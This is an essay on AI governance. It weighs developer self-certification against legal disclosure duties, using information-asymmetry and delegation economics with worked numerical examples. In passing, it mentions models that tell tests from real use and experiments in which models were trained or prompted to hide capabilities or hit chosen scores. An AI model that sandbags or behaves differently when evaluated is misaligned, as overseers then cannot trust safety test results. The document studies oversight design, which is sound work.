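# Does AI developers' superior knowledge justify self-certification or a duty to disclose?

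## The argument from developers' superior knowledge

Information asymmetry exists when one party to a decision knows relevant facts that the other does not. The standard example is the used-car market, where the seller knows the car's faults and the buyer has to guess. In AI policy, the term refers to the fact that the companies training the most capable models, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, know more about them than governments, outside researchers and the public do. Hardly anyone disputes that this asymmetry exists, but people disagree about what follows from it. Some conclude that the companies should assess the safety of their own models, because nobody else understands those models as well. Others conclude that the law should require the companies to disclose what they know, so that someone with no financial stake in the result can assess the models' safety.

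### What developers know and outsiders do not

The second International AI Safety Report, a scientific review by more than 100 experts, lists information asymmetry as one of four obstacles to managing AI risk (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). Developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems they found during development, and how the model did on internal tests, and they keep much of this private. The leading companies also run more capable systems internally than the ones they sell, so outsiders who test the public product may be testing a weaker system than the company's staff use.

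A company that runs a model on its own servers can also log what people ask and what the model answers, though with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, much of that record never reaches the developer. Logs matter because test scores are a poor guide to behaviour in real use. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which language models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on standard benchmarks as more reliable models did.

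Companies have legitimate reasons for withholding information: they want to protect intellectual property, stay ahead of competitors and keep their models secure. But secrecy can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed training data, and it makes safety work harder. Filtering the training data can stop a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge, for example about biological threats, but an assessor who cannot see the data cannot tell how well the filtering worked. Outsiders cannot get around the secrecy by building a copy, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Bengio and colleagues estimate that this cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

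Developers know more about their models than anyone else does, but they may still be far from knowing whether a model is safe. They often cannot trace how a given input leads to a given output, and models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes the developers' own test results harder to trust.

### Four terms

Under self-certification, a developer judges whether its own model meets a safety standard, and its judgement stands unless someone later challenges it. Many leading developers have a frontier AI framework, which is a set of written rules for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk from their most capable models. A company would certify itself if it tested a new model under its framework, concluded that the model would not seriously help a novice with a biological weapon, and released it on that basis. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism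 for validating such decisions before release.

A disclosure duty is a legal obligation to give specified information to a regulator, an independent assessor or the public. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a memo by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues on how to divide up the work of designing safety tests, suggests requiring companies to publish a report on the tests they develop or run. The report would leave out anything that would endanger trade secrets or public safety, but public bodies could demand a fuller version.

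An independent assessor is a public body or outside organisation that judges a developer's safety and has no stake in the result. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, is an example. METR and Apollo Research, private organisations that test models for dangerous autonomy and for hidden scheming, can also fill this role. But Thurnherr and colleagues warn that a private assessor that depends on repeat business from developers has a reason to produce results those developers like.

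Information is verifiable if the recipient can check whether it is true. The statement "We tested the model carefully and found no serious risk" gives the recipient nothing to check. Test logs are verifiable if the developer also provides the exact prompts, the scoring rules and access to the same version of the model, because another team can then rerun the test and see whether it gets a similar score.

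A law could combine self-certification with a duty to disclose. The developer would decide whether its system meets the requirements, but would have to show its evidence.

### Two arguments from one fact

The argument for self-assessment runs as follows.

1. The developer knows more about its model than anyone else does.
2. Whoever knows most about a model is best placed to judge whether it is safe.
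3. So the developer should judge whether its model is safe.

"Best placed to judge" can mean both that developers are able to reach the right answer and that they are likely to act on it and report it. Their knowledge gives them only the ability, so the argument also needs the premise that they will judge and report in the public's interest.

An example with invented figures shows why the argument depends on that premise. Suppose that releasing a model now, without three more months of testing, is worth $100 million to the developer. Early release also carries an expected harm of $300 million, of which $20 million would fall on the developer through lawsuits and lost customers and the rest on other people. A developer that knows these figures exactly and considers only its own profit will release early, for an expected net gain of $80 million. Society as a whole, including the developer,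 can expect a net loss of $200 million. Better information would not change the decision, because the developer already knows the figures.

Real developers face the pressures in the example, although they are not pure profit-seekers and a disaster would hurt them too. Bengio and colleagues observe that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, and that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious competitor. Economists have formal models of how far a developer's interests can diverge from the public's before the harm from that divergence outweighs the benefit of the developer's extra knowledge.

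Scholars of regulation noticed the missing premise long before anyone applied the argument to AI. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) assume for the sake of analysis that firms can work out how to prevent harm more easily than governments can, but say that this assumption "by itself, does not determine the choice of instrument". Firms lack the motive to bear the costs of prevention or to reveal what they know.

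The claim that whoever knows most judges best is shaky even if no one lies. Testing for a dangerous capability is a kind of search, and a team that stops early will find less. Thurnherr and colleagues warn that a conflict of interest can lead to gentler tests or more favorable readings of the results, and they point to experiments in which researchers trained or prompted models to hide particular capabilities or hit a chosen score. A team with good motives can also go wrong because it works alone. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, reports in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that outsiders who rerun a developer's tests sometimes find errors in how the developer carried them out, or find that the results change with small differences in prompt wording that the original team never tried.

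The argument for disclosure has the same shape.

1. The developer knows more about its model than anyone else does.
2. An independent assessor cannot judge the model well without that knowledge.
3. So the law should make the developer hand the knowledge to an independent assessor.

This argument also has gaps, because it assumes that the knowledge can leave the company and that the people who receive it can use it. It also needs the information to be true and complete, which is a problem for any regime that relies on information from firms. US meat inspection shows how recipients can fall short. Under food safety rules from the 1990s, government inspectors could read meat processors' safety plans and all related records, and the Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every plant it regulated. Coglianese and Lazer relate that in 2002 the General Accounting Office, which audits the federal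 government for Congress, reported that those inspectors typically lacked the expertise to evaluate the plans. The government therefore could not make full use of its access. Whether today's AI assessors are better equipped is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies by type of risk.

### Facts and skill

Both arguments group different kinds of knowledge together. Some of what a developer knows consists of facts it can write down and send to someone, such as which datasets it used, what a model scored, what went wrong during a training run, and how staff are using an unreleased system.

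The rest of what developers know is skill in elicitation, which means finding out what a model can do by trying different prompts, tools and supporting software until it performs as well as it can. Developers do not deliberately design most of these capabilities, and Thurnherr and colleagues note that clever prompting can bring out behaviour that the developer did not expect or had even tried to prevent. An engineer who has done this work for a year with one family of models learns to judge whether a low score means that the model cannot do the task or that someone set up the test badly. The engineer cannot pass on that judgement in a document. Management theory calls such know-how specific knowledge, and its distinguishing feature, according to the textbook chapter *Specific Knowledge*, is that it is difficult to communicate. Organisations often therefore leave the decision to the person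 who has it.

The distinction between facts and skill supports part of each side's case. If the developer's advantage consists of facts, it can disclose them, so the advantage is no reason to leave the judgement with the developer. But if the advantage is skill, a disclosure duty alone may produce documents that nobody outside can interpret properly. Thurnherr and colleagues make this point about test results, which can be hard to read correctly without detailed knowledge of how the test was built.

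Still, an outsider does not always need to acquire the developer's skill. A regulator can choose the question, have the developer's own staff run the test, and demand the complete record. This gives the regulator a result it can check, though the record cannot show what the staff would have found by trying harder. Developers can also give outside assessors more access. Thurnherr and colleagues mention research interfaces that offer deeper access to a model than ordinary customers get, and arrangements under which outside specialists work on the company's own servers.

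The distinction also exposes a weakness in the premise that the two arguments share. Developers know most about their models, but not necessarily about the dangers. Judging whether a model could help someone make a pathogen requires knowledge of pathogens as well as of the model, and some of that knowledge is classified. Thurnherr and colleagues ask first who is capable of developing a test, and then who among the capable is suitable. They assign tests of whether a model can give detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons to public bodies, because such tests may require secret information and deep access to the model, and the stakes for third parties are very high. For tests of whether a model helps novices by pulling together public information, which need no secret information, they would fund several outside groups and perhaps also oblige companies to develop some tests, so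 long as others can verify them. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers may lack the data or expertise for highly specialised or classified areas.

### The case for self-assessment at its best

A good defence of self-assessment rests on the claim that having developers use their own knowledge is cheaper and more flexible than transferring it to others, and for some purposes safer, not just on the claim that developers know most.

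The oldest part of the argument concerns cost. *Self-Regulation* (Ogus 1997), a survey of the law-and-economics literature, gives several reasons why a legislature might hand rule-making to a body drawn from the trade. Such a body knows the trade's practices and technical possibilities, so it spends less on working out what the rules should be. That knowledge, along with the trust between people in the same line of work, also lets it monitor and enforce the rules more cheaply. It can amend them faster because its procedures are less formal. The trade also pays the administrative costs, whereas taxpayers normally fund a public agency. These savings matter most when good behaviour is hard to define in advance, and the survey gives advertising as an example. The safety of a general-purpose AI model is surely harder to define than the honesty of an advertisement.

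The argument from flexibility comes from Coglianese and Lazer. A regulator can prescribe methods, such as a particular chimney filter, which works when firms are alike and their technology is stable. It can also prescribe results, such as an emissions limit, which works when it can measure them at reasonable cost. Where firms differ widely and results are hard to measure, neither approach works well, and Coglianese and Lazer recommend what they call management-based regulation. The regulator orders each firm to study its own hazards, write a plan for controlling them and keep records, but largely leaves the plan's content to the firm. Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue in *Leashes, not guardrails* that AI closely fits these conditions, because models have too many uses and change too fast for fixed rules, and regulators know less than developers from the start.

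Developers also have closer access to their own models. Designing a test sometimes requires working closely with a particular model, and Thurnherr and colleagues accept that development by the company itself can be a valuable and cost-effective option in such cases. Outside assessors with the right skills are scarce. Each additional person who learns exactly how a safeguard works might also leak that information to people who want to defeat it, so the Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to receive only the minimum information they need.

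This is a serious case. It supports less than full self-certification, however, and most of its own sources say so.

Ogus is writing about collective bodies, which have a reason to discipline a careless member because one firm's bad work damages the reputation of all the others. A single developer judging its own model has no colleagues whose reputations depend on its work. According to the survey, standards that one firm's management sets for itself need no legal force if suppliers compete, consumers have adequate information, and nobody outside the transaction gets hurt. AI developers compete, but consumers lack adequate information, which is the premise of the argument for self-assessment, and much of AI safety regulation is meant to prevent harm to outsiders. Even collective bodies have a mixed record. Studies of several self-regulating industries found that the bodies began to enforce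 their rules aggressively only when they saw a threat of state intervention. Ogus quotes the economist John Kay's verdict that with self-regulation "regulatory capture is there from the outset", meaning that the regulator serves the firms it regulates from the start.

Management-based regulation likewise leaves planning to firms and has someone else check it. Coglianese and Lazer explain why both the planning and its implementation need checking when a firm's interests diverge from the public's. If the regulator cannot evaluate how firms plan, firms will write plans that keep their own costs down. If it can evaluate only the planning, they will write good plans and leave the expensive parts undone. The US food safety rules followed this logic. Processors did not need advance approval for their plans, but inspectors could read every record and take their own samples. Coglianese and Crum apply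 the same features to AI. Regulators would have access to a company's documentation, data and training information, and could also require outside audits. As evidence that the approach works, they cite falls in foodborne illness after the food safety rules and in toxic air pollution in states with pollution-planning laws. The food result comes from firms that planned under inspection, so it is little evidence of what firms would do without it. The pollution result gives more support to self-assessment, since at least one of those state laws, in Massachusetts, did not oblige firms to carry out their plans, although a state-authorised planner had to certify each one.

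Where a capable developer's interests diverge from the public's, Thurnherr and colleagues ask whether a public body would notice if the developer's test did not work, and how long that would take. On this view, the developer may do the testing as long as someone else can tell when it is done badly, so trusting self-assessment requires verifiable information.

The developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, also sees a role for outside assessments, which it says "complement – but do not replace" internal safety processes. Internal teams contribute deep knowledge of their systems, while outsiders contribute a fresh eye and expertise that the company lacks. Outsiders can confirm a developer's results by rerunning its tests or examining its reasoning, and they can probe the model with their own methods. But the Forum's report describes a voluntary practice, in which developers bring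 in assessors "where appropriate" and decide which times and depths of assessment are most useful. A disclosure duty would take some of those decisions away from developers.

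## When to let the better-informed party decide

Economists call it delegation when someone leaves a decision to a better-informed party. A head office delegates when it lets a division manager choose an investment, and a government would delegate if it let AI developers certify their own models. The problem in both cases is bias, the gap between the decision the informed party prefers and the one that is best for whoever delegates. Bengt Holmström first analysed this problem formally in 1977. Later economists worked out how to calculate, at least in simple cases, how much bias is worth tolerating to benefit from the informed party's knowledge.

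### A model of biased advice

The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). Economists usually illustrate it with one simple case, which *The Economics of Advice* (Ottaviani, 2000) works through for financial advisers and their clients. To apply it to AI, suppose a regulator acting for the public has to decide how freely a developer may release a new AI model, on a scale from 0 (the model stays inside the company) to 1 (anyone may download it). The best point for the public, x, depends on how dangerous the model is. The developer knows x, while the regulator knows only that x is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

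If the release ends up at a point a other than x, the public's loss is (a − x)², so large errors do far more harm than small ones. The developer wants a freer release than is good for the public. Its preferred point is x + b, where b is its bias, and its loss is the squared distance from that point.

A regulator that decides without knowing x does best to pick the midpoint, 0.5. Its error ranges from 0 to 0.5, and the squared error averages 1/12, or about 0.083. If the regulator delegates, the developer always picks x + b, so the error is b and the loss is b².

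The regulator could also ask the developer what x is and then decide for itself. Crawford and Sobel treat the answer as cheap talk, meaning a statement that the developer can make without penalty and that nobody can check. Full honesty breaks down under these conditions. Suppose b is 0.1 and the regulator believes whatever it hears. A developer whose model belongs at 0.4 would report 0.5 and get exactly the release it wants. The regulator can foresee this, so it stops taking reports literally.

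Crawford and Sobel proved that only vague reports can be credible, ones that in effect tell the regulator which of several ranges x falls in. With b = 0.1 there can be two ranges, "low" for anything below 0.3 and "high" for anything above. The regulator responds by picking the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". A developer exactly on the border, at x = 0.3, would like 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both, so it gains nothing by switching reports. Developers below the border prefer 0.15 and those above it prefer 0.65, so all of them report truthfully.

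For the borders to balance in this way, each range has to be wider than the one below it by 4b. That limits how many ranges fit on the scale. With b = 0.1, adding a third range would mean making the second 0.4 wider than the first and the third 0.8 wider, which is already more than the whole scale. In general, the number of ranges N can be no more than the largest whole number for which 2N(N − 1)b is below 1. With that many ranges, the average loss is

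1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

The first term is the loss if all the ranges had the same width, and the second is the extra loss from their unequal widths. Reports get vaguer as the bias grows. At b = 0.2, "low" covers only the bottom tenth of the scale. From b = 0.25 upward, the developer cannot credibly convey anything.

### Why delegation beats an unverifiable report

The average losses to the public come out as follows.

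| Bias b | Deciding in ignorance | Best unverified report | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 |

At the two smaller biases, the regulator does better to let the developer decide than to ask for a report and decide itself. Dessein (2002) showed in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* that this holds well beyond the simple case. A principal should delegate rather than rely on unverifiable reports as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty.

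When the bias b is small, delegation works better because the developer's decision is only slightly off and uses everything the developer knows. A decision based on a report is right on average, but much of the developer's knowledge never reaches the regulator, which causes a far bigger loss. For small b, the loss is roughly b/3 with a report and b² with delegation. At b = 0.01, that is 0.0033 with a report and 0.0001 with delegation. Delegation is still better from b = 0.25 to about 0.289, even though the developer can tell the regulator nothing credible in that range. Above that range, b² exceeds 1/12, the expected loss if the regulator decides without the developer's information, so the regulator should ignore the developer if the only alternative is to trust it completely.

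The strongest formal case for self-assessment is that a regulator does worse when it overrules a developer based on assurances it cannot check than when it leaves the decision to the developer. But the regulator must commit to not intervening. Once it sees the developer's choice, it will want to subtract the developer's bias, b, and a developer that expects this correction will go back to being vague. Dessein found that even keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off, unless the conflict of interest is extreme.

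Ottaviani, following Holmström, shows that the principal does best to let the agent choose freely up to a ceiling of 1 − b. This lowers the loss from b² under unlimited delegation to b² − (4/3)b³, which is 0.009 at b = 0.1, 0.029 at b = 0.2 and 0.054 at b = 0.3. So it is still worth letting a developer with a bias of 0.3 decide if the regulator can, for example, rule out the most open kinds of release in advance. But the regulator has to know how biased the developer is to set the ceiling correctly.

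Real audiences, unlike the wary regulator in the model, can also include people who take reports at face value. Ottaviani considers an adviser who faces a mix of sophisticated and naive listeners and cannot tell them apart. In one possible outcome, the adviser inflates every report by b/(1 − p), where p is the share of sophisticated listeners. With b = 0.1 and an evenly mixed audience, the inflation is 0.2. The sophisticated half subtract it and learn the truth, while the naive half suffer a loss of 0.04, four times their loss under plain delegation. A developer that publishes a safety report for both experts and laypeople has this kind of audience.

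Dessein's result also assumes that everyone knows the bias and that the bias does not depend on what the developer has found. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, point out that the comparison can go either way when the bias does depend on the findings. That seems closer to AI, where the developer and the public both want the model released if the tests come back clean, and disagree mainly when the tests turn up a problem.

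Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof ran a laboratory experiment with this structure. A manager had to pick one of three projects, and only the worker could see which of four situations they were in. In three of them, both preferred the same project. In the fourth, the manager's favourite paid the manager 120 points and the worker 10, and the worker's favourite paid the reverse. The manager could keep the decision and listen to the worker, or delegate it, with the option of removing some projects from the worker's options first. Workers almost always told the truth when interests agreed and distorted it when they conflicted. Their messages carried more information than the simplest versions of the theory predict, and managers often kept the decision. Managers who delegated restricted the worker's options more when conflict was more likely.

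These results make unverified reports look somewhat better than the table does. But the workers were honest in situations where nobody needed protection from them, and a regulator cares most about situations where someone does.

### Adding verified disclosure

A disclosure duty is meant to create an option that the comparison so far leaves out. Under this option, the developer hands over its test logs and other records, and an independent assessor works out x from them. The analysis below is a simple extension of the same arithmetic and does not come from Crawford and Sobel's paper or Dessein's.

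Let e be the average squared error that remains after the assessor studies the records. Let c be the burden of obtaining and checking them, including delays to useful releases and damage from any leaked secrets, in the same units as the public's loss. The total loss is then c + e under verified disclosure and still b² under delegation. Disclosure is better when c + e is below b².

Suppose the assessor is typically off by 0.1 on the scale, so e is 0.01, and that c is 0.02. Verified disclosure then produces a total loss of 0.03. That is less than the 0.04 loss from delegating to a developer with a bias of 0.2, but three times the 0.01 loss from delegating to a developer with a bias of 0.1.

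Now make the knowledge gap bigger. Let x lie anywhere on a scale of length L, where L was 1 before, so that a larger L means a more ignorant regulator. Deciding in ignorance costs L²/12. Delegation still costs b², because the developer knows x wherever it lies, and verified disclosure still costs c + e. Take b = 0.3 and c + e = 0.03:

| Length of scale L | Deciding in ignorance | Delegation | Verified disclosure |
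|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.030 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.090 | 0.030 |

Doubling the knowledge gap changes delegation from slightly worse than regulating in ignorance to almost four times better, but it does not affect the comparison between delegation and verified disclosure. The size of the gap determines only whether the developer's information is worth using. Whether to let the developer act on that information or require its disclosure depends on the developer's bias and on how cheaply and accurately someone else can check. Developers' superior knowledge is therefore a good argument against regulating in ignorance, but it does not favour self-certification over disclosure.

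The conclusion holds even if developers understand their models imperfectly. If the developer's estimate of x has a mean squared error of v, that error affects both options equally, so it cancels when they are compared. If the assessor also knows things the developer does not, such as classified facts about pathogens, disclosure has a further advantage.

A wider gap can make delegation better than disclosure if c or e grows with the gap. Suppose the assessor always misses a tenth of the original uncertainty, so that e is L²/120, and let c be 0.01 and b 0.2. At L = 1, the loss from disclosure is 0.018, compared with 0.040 from delegation. At L = 2, the loss from disclosure rises to 0.043, slightly more than from delegation. Such growth in e could occur where the developer's advantage is skill rather than recorded facts, and c could grow because a developer that knows more has more secrets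 to leak.

Defenders of self-assessment therefore have a good reply, but it differs from the usual argument. They have to show that some of the developer's knowledge is lost on the way to the assessor, and that the more the developer knows, the more is lost. We need evidence, not just the algebra, to know whether assessors can use what they receive and report it honestly.

A ceiling on the developer's discretion also makes the knowledge gap matter again, but this time a larger gap favors disclosure. On a scale of length L, delegation with a ceiling produces a loss of b² − (4/3)b³/L. With b = 0.2, the loss rises from 0.029 to 0.035 as L goes from 1 to 2, because the ceiling affects a smaller share of cases.

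A regulator can also use different methods for different models. Halac and Yared (2016), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, add audits to the delegation problem. Audits in the paper cost money and reveal the truth perfectly. If they are cheap enough, the best rule lets the agent choose freely up to a threshold, and an agent that wants to go substantially higher has to request an audit. Firms budget capital in much the same way, giving each division a spending limit and reviewing anything above it.

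Halac and Yared also prove that auditing every case is never best, however little audits cost. In the release example with a bias of 0.2, suppose a perfect audit costs 0.02, so that auditing every case gives an average loss of 0.020. If the developer may instead choose any level up to 0.14 without an audit, and must be audited to go higher, the average loss falls to about 0.018. Developers with quite dangerous models stop at the threshold, because they would face an audit if they claimed to have safer ones. The gain is small in this example, but the rule also requires fewer audits, which matters if competent assessors are scarce.

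When audits cost more, a regulator can sometimes do better by auditing only the middle range of cases, but it must then stick to decisions that it knows are wasteful once the audit is over. A regulator that cannot commit to this should use the threshold rule whenever audits are worth having. *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (2025) reaches the related conclusion that, when an expert picks one of several options on someone else's behalf, neither pure delegation nor pure inspection guarantees a fixed fraction of what the best policy would achieve. A good policy therefore has to combine them.

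### Yes-or-no decisions

Some decisions about AI models are binary, as when a regulator can only allow or block a release. *Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2014) studies such choices and finds that delegation loses its advantage.

An example with invented payoffs shows how their model works. A new AI model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. Releasing a safe one is worth 1 to the public, releasing a dangerous one is worth −2, and blocking the release is worth 0. A regulator with no further information would block it, since release has an expected value of −0.5. The developer has a test result s between 0 and 1, and high results are more common for safe models. The probability density of s is 2s if the model is safe and 2(1 − s) if it is dangerous. The public is best off if the model is released only when s is at least 2/3.

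A biased developer also gets a private gain from releasing a safe model, so it accepts weaker results. If that gain is 1, its cutoff is 1/2. The chance that a dangerous model gets released rises from 11% to 25%, and the public's expected benefit falls from 0.167 to 0.125. That is still better than blocking every model, so the regulator follows the developer's recommendation, and the outcome is the same as if the regulator had delegated the decision.

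With a continuous scale, the regulator could reduce the developer's choice by b, and the developer was vague because it anticipated this. When there are just two options, the regulator can only accept or reject the developer's recommendation, so the developer can recommend what it wants.

If the private gain exceeds 3, the developer's cutoff drops below 1/3 and its recommendations to release do more harm than good on average. A regulator that kept the final say then blocks the release whatever the developer recommends, but a regulator that delegated cannot block it. So in the setting of Garfagnini and colleagues, an uninformed regulator loses nothing by keeping the final say, and it gains when the developer is strongly biased. Dessein's argument against vetoes does not apply to a simple decision on whether to release.

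If the regulator has evidence of its own, for example from a government laboratory, it can overrule the developer when that evidence is strong and follow the developer's recommendation when it is inconclusive. Garfagnini and colleagues show that taking the developer's advice is then better than delegating the decision to it, provided that the developer can send more than a yes or no.

They also find that advice works better than a rule requiring both parties to consent. Under that rule, the developer can vote yes on weaker evidence, because a yes takes effect only if the regulator agrees. The developer's approval is therefore less informative, even though requiring two approvals may look more cautious.

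### What makes the bias large or small

Nobody can calculate b from a company's accounts, but the forces behind it are fairly well known. One is that other people bear much of the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. Its example is the use of a system to make intimate images of people without their consent. The price of the product doesn't reflect the harm to the victims.

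Pressure to release before competitors do adds to the bias. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, thinks this matters more than the usual worry that companies could not pay for a disaster. OpenAI's $300 billion valuation in March 2025 was roughly 75 times its last annual revenue, so investors were evidently paying for a large share of a future market. Trout also notes that the heads of the leading companies describe the race to human-level AI as a contest over the fate of humanity. People who believe that will accept risks that an ordinary profit calculation would not justify. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks and argues for compulsory insurance, so he has a stake in finding that market discipline falls short, but the incentives he describes are easy to see.

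A developer can be biased even if a catastrophe would hit it as hard as everyone else. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the racers share the danger equally. A company that expects a rival to take the risk anyway has less reason to hold back, because if it waited, it would lose the prize and still face the threat.

Honest error may explain some of the gap between developers' decisions and the public's interest. Trout expects overconfidence in a young industry full of venture-backed start-ups. Whether a developer releases AI systems too freely out of greed or optimism makes no difference to the decision to delegate, since the loss is the same.

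For some risks, however, customers give developers a reason to make their models safer. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency's reputation suffers. Competition leads the agencies to invest more in preventing such errors than would maximise the industry's total profit. The supplier can charge a higher fee for a safer model, but it may underinvest because it does not capture the full value of the improvement. Tsoy's model covers errors that more training data can reduce, and excludes catastrophic risks.

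The bias is therefore likely to be smallest for faults that paying customers notice, and larger for harm to strangers. Trout similarly finds that market forces reinforce liability for accidents that hurt a product's buyers, but do so much less for accidents that hurt others. If that is right, self-assessment is easier to defend for a chatbot's everyday mistakes than for help with biological weapons, even if the developer's knowledge advantage is equally large in both cases.

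Concern for reputation does less to prevent large accidents than one might hope. Trout expects a serious AI disaster to damage the whole industry's reputation, and compares it to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Each company would then bear only part of the reputational damage from its own carelessness.

Liability is the most direct way to counter the bias, because the developer pays for harm to others but still makes the decision. In the opening section's invented example, a developer stood to gain $100 million from an early release that carried $300 million in expected harm. It would change its mind if it expected courts to make it pay for more than a third of that harm.

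*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) sets out when the better-informed party can be relied on to decide. The choice between liability and regulation depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. A companion model, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), assumes that regulators know too little about the risk and that firms may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay. Under these conditions, neither liability nor regulation is sufficient alone, and Shavell finds that using both is generally better.

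AI developers vary widely in their ability to pay. Trout asks which of them could survive a sudden liability of $20 billion, about as much as insurers could feasibly cover. On figures from mid-2025, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft clearly could, while many start-ups plausibly could not. But a lawsuit against any developer may fail, because harms are difficult to trace to a particular design choice and responsibility is spread over the company that trained the model, the one that built an application on it, and the user. Bengio and colleagues note that tracing is harder still because companies do not publish full information about how they manage risk. To that extent the knowledge gap itself increases the bias. A developer has less to fear from the courts when outsiders can find out less, which makes leaving the decision to the developer worse for the public.

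## What firms reveal and test under voluntary and compulsory disclosure

Verified disclosure can work better than delegation, but the law may not need to compel it. Economists have a well-known argument that firms will disclose voluntarily if they can prove their claims and their audience thinks carefully about why a firm might stay silent. Some economists also warn that compulsion can backfire, because a firm that must publish its test results may decide not to run the tests.

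### How silence unravels

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each made the case for voluntary disclosure in 1981. Suppose many firms sell products whose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Each firm knows its own quality and can prove it at no cost, for example by publishing test logs. It may stay silent but cannot lie. Buyers pay in proportion to the quality they expect.

If every firm stayed silent, buyers would expect the average quality, 0.5. A firm at 0.8 would therefore gain by publishing, as would every other firm above 0.5. Buyers would then know that the silent firms lie between 0 and 0.5, and expect 0.25 from them. Firms between 0.25 and 0.5 would then gain by publishing too, which lowers the expected quality of the rest to 0.125. After ten rounds it is below 0.0005. Economists call this process unravelling. It ends when only the worst firms have nothing to gain from publishing,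 and buyers take silence as proof of the lowest quality. Firms and buyers who reason this far ahead will reach this outcome without going through the rounds.

In the cheap-talk model, a developer with a bias of 0.25 or more could not credibly tell the regulator anything. Unravelling works however biased the firm is, because the firm can withhold verifiable information but cannot distort it. If unravelling held for AI, developers whose models had passed a test for help with biological weapons would publish the results, everyone would assume that the other models had failed, and a disclosure duty would add nothing.

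### Why some firms stay silent anyway

Robert Verrecchia showed in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) that unravelling stops early if publishing is costly. The cost might be the work of preparing a report, or the advantage it gives competitors. Suppose it is 0.1 on the quality scale. If all firms below 0.2 stay silent, buyers expect 0.1 from them on average. A firm at 0.2 would also end up with 0.1 if it published, after subtracting the cost, and firms below it would do worse by publishing than by staying silent. The bottom fifth therefore stay silent. In this example the cut-off is always twice the cost, so lowering the cost shrinks the silent group. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) offers one way to lower it for models that developers use in-house, which is to protect proprietary workflows by publishing only high-level summaries of how they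 use the models.

A bigger problem for safety is that outsiders may not know whether a firm has any results to publish. Ronald Dye analysed this case in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). If only half of the firms have tested their products and buyers cannot tell which ones, a silent firm may simply have nothing to report.

Take 100 such firms. The 50 without results have an average quality of 0.5. If tested firms below 0.41 stay silent, about 21 more firms, with an average of 0.21, join them. The 71 silent firms together average 0.41, so buyers expect a quality of 0.41 from any silent firm. A tested firm above 0.41 gains by publishing and one below it would lose, so the process stops there. More generally, if a share u of firms has no results, the cut-off is √u/(1 + √u).

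| Firms with results | Tested firms stay silent below | Share of all firms that are silent | Share of silent firms hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

Under voluntary disclosure, the firms that stay silent are the ones with the worst products, which a safety regulator most wants to find. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, say these firms benefit from being mistaken for firms that do not know their own risk. Even when only one firm in a hundred really does not know its risk, the tested firms with the worst products can still pass as untested.

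This seems a fair description of AI. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* recommends that developers say whether and how they have stress-tested their safeguards, but says they are likely to be reluctant to release results that suggest the safeguards are weak. If a developer discloses nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether its safeguards failed the test or it never ran one.

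An honest firm with no results would like to prove that it has none, but Polinsky and Shavell assume that it cannot, because a private auditor has no reliable way to find out what a firm knows. Governments have stronger tools, such as subpoenas and testimony under oath. A modest legal duty to state truthfully which tests a company has run might therefore allow unravelling to resume, because an audience that knows results exist will again take silence about them as a bad sign.

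### How people read silence

Unravelling also needs an audience that expects the worst from a silent firm. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in the laboratory. In the game, one player chose whether to disclose private information, and another player then had to act. Informed players disclosed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected the other player to react, and on average those expectations were correct.

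Many players on the receiving end were too trusting when they did not get repeated feedback. Their actions matched their stated beliefs about the undisclosed information, so mistaken beliefs largely explain the error. People who judge AI developers seldom get such feedback, because nobody tells them afterwards what an unpublished test found.

Low-quality firms can benefit from silence when some buyers are too trusting. In the original example, all firms know their quality and can publish for free. If half of the buyers naively expect 0.5 from any silent firm and the rest reason correctly, firms below one third stay silent. The careful buyers expect one sixth from these firms and the naive ones expect 0.5, for an average of one third. If only a fifth of buyers are naive, the bottom sixth of firms still stay silent.

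A VoxEU column on the experiment concludes that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence". Doing so would be cheaper than a disclosure duty. But a warning that made people suspicious enough of firms that hide bad results would probably also make them too suspicious of firms that have none.

### What AI companies publish

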